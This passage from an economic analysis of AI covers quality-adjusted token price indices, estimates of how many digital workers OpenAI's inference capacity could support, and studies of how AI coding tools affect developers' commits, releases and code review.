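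*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu built a hedonic index of token prices at constant capability from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. An index that followed each model's own price fell by 7% a year, because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead introduced better models at similar prices.

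Gundlach and colleagues follow the models with the best value, while Zhu's index also covers expensive and outdated models. The choice of models has a large effect on any estimate of S. Treating each price index as 1/(H × S), with H growing 49% a year, would give growth in S of 12% a year from Zhu's index, 3.6-fold a year from GPQA Diamond and 7.8-fold a year from the AIME.

Zhu's rate also depends on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models worked differently for models from different years, possibly because test questions had leaked into training data. Excluding those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the central estimate under all three of Zhu's statistical methods, in one case from 0.89 to 0.38. The index depends on the distances between models, which can change even when their ranking barely does. The joint model of algorithmic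 progress has the same weakness because it also converts distances on a benchmark scale into compute.

Zhu could not establish whether quality-adjusted prices per finished task rose or fell. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Zhu withdraws the per-task result reported in the August version. The only token counts came from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the data could not show any change in how many tokens a model used. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data therefore neither confirm nor contradict that estimate.

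Prices also reflect scarcity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026, and scarce capacity is one possible explanation. An economist who estimated S directly from these prices might wrongly conclude that algorithms had stopped improving.

### Digital workers from actual inference capacity

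In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough inference capacity for 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divided OpenAI's total capacity by the capacity needed per worker. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI produced a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which at realistic utilisation perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so these chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method multiplied 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other uses, which gives 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

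The number of tokens needed per worker is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million tokens a day combines both approaches. The table keeps OpenAI's capacity fixed and changes only the number of tokens needed per worker.

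| Need per digital worker | Basis | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 500,000 tokens a day | Research tasks, from Chan and colleagues | 38 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day | METR's tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens a day | METR's tasks, high end | 2.4 million |
| 10^15 FLOP per second, eight hours a day | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 350,000 |
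| 10^16 FLOP per second, eight hours a day | Davidson's assumption | 35,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP a year | The hardest task in *GATE*, with S at 1 | 3,700 |

Epoch AI's own comparison with the brain assumes workers who never stop, and gives about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but its figures imply a factor of about 70.

The token-based results are higher than the brain-based ones because GPT-5 uses less computation than a brain on the tasks it can do. GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP on a day of METR's tasks, while a brain at Carlsmith's rate uses 3 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours. The same numbers fit *GATE* poorly. In *GATE*, AI in 2025 can do only the easiest 10% of tasks, none of which needs more than about 10^16 FLOP a year. GPT-5 used more than that on a single day of METR's tasks, which would fall around the middle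 of *GATE*'s scale or higher. AI either reached harder tasks earlier than the model allows or does easy tasks far less efficiently than it assumes.

Epoch AI has since put OpenAI's total capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million in the 2025 estimate. If the share used for inference and the compute needed per worker stay the same, the count rises from 7 million to 11 million. If the compute needed per worker also fell threefold, as the cost of the FrontierMath score did, the count would be 32 million. If it fell 8.6-fold, as the number of tokens did, the count would be 93 million, although this ignores any increase in compute per token. These counts also leave out limits on memory speed.

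Two personal blogs use different methods and reach totals similar to Epoch AI's, but their totals cover the whole world, while Epoch AI counted the workers that one company could run. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million digital workers, and Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates about 8 million. The first blog assumes that each worker needs 57.6 million output tokens per month, or 2.9 million per working day. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens would be enough for OpenAI alone to run 6.6 million workers.

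### Software developers

These counts measure how much work AI could do, and studies of developers show how much of it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

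Later stages of production gained much less. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in commits led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise correspondingly.

The number of digital workers therefore depends on which output one counts. If a developer with AI makes 2.8 times as many commits, the AI does the work of 1.8 developers at that stage. It adds 0.3 of a developer when measured by releases, and perhaps none when measured by downloads. Estimates from inference capacity are closer to the commit measure, because they are based on the tasks that tokens complete, not on how much people use the results.

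Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. If the formula for combining tasks gives equal weight to coding and everything else, a 2.8-fold rise in coding raises output by 24% at that elasticity and by 54% at *GATE*'s default of about 0.6. The observed 30% is much closer to 24%. With these weights and an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. The estimate describes developers who were still adapting to the tools. Over a longer period, they could shift their own time to testing and release, or AI could take over those stages too.

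*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows one such bottleneck at a company that told its 802 developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

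For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. The company kept pace by letting more changes bypass human reviewers, and the remaining reviewers did not become faster. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, which partly offset the time saved in writing them. If automated review is as reliable as human review, AI has taken over a second task and removed part of the bottleneck. If it misses more errors, the number of pull requests overstates the company's gain. In either case, a digital programmer creates work for reviewers, which the simple count of workers leaves out.

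A count of AI-written code can also include work that people would otherwise have done. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. If people had kept writing as many functions as before, total output would have risen by 41%, but the study estimates that quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, rose by only 3.6%. Most of the AI-written functions therefore probably replaced human ones. People may have spent the saved time on design, meetings or leisure, which code records don't show.

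Spending on AI is an even less direct measure of labour. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace would multiply usage about 4,000-fold over a year. But researchers may use thousands of times as many tokens without making discoveries thousands of times as fast, and whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability raises research productivity.
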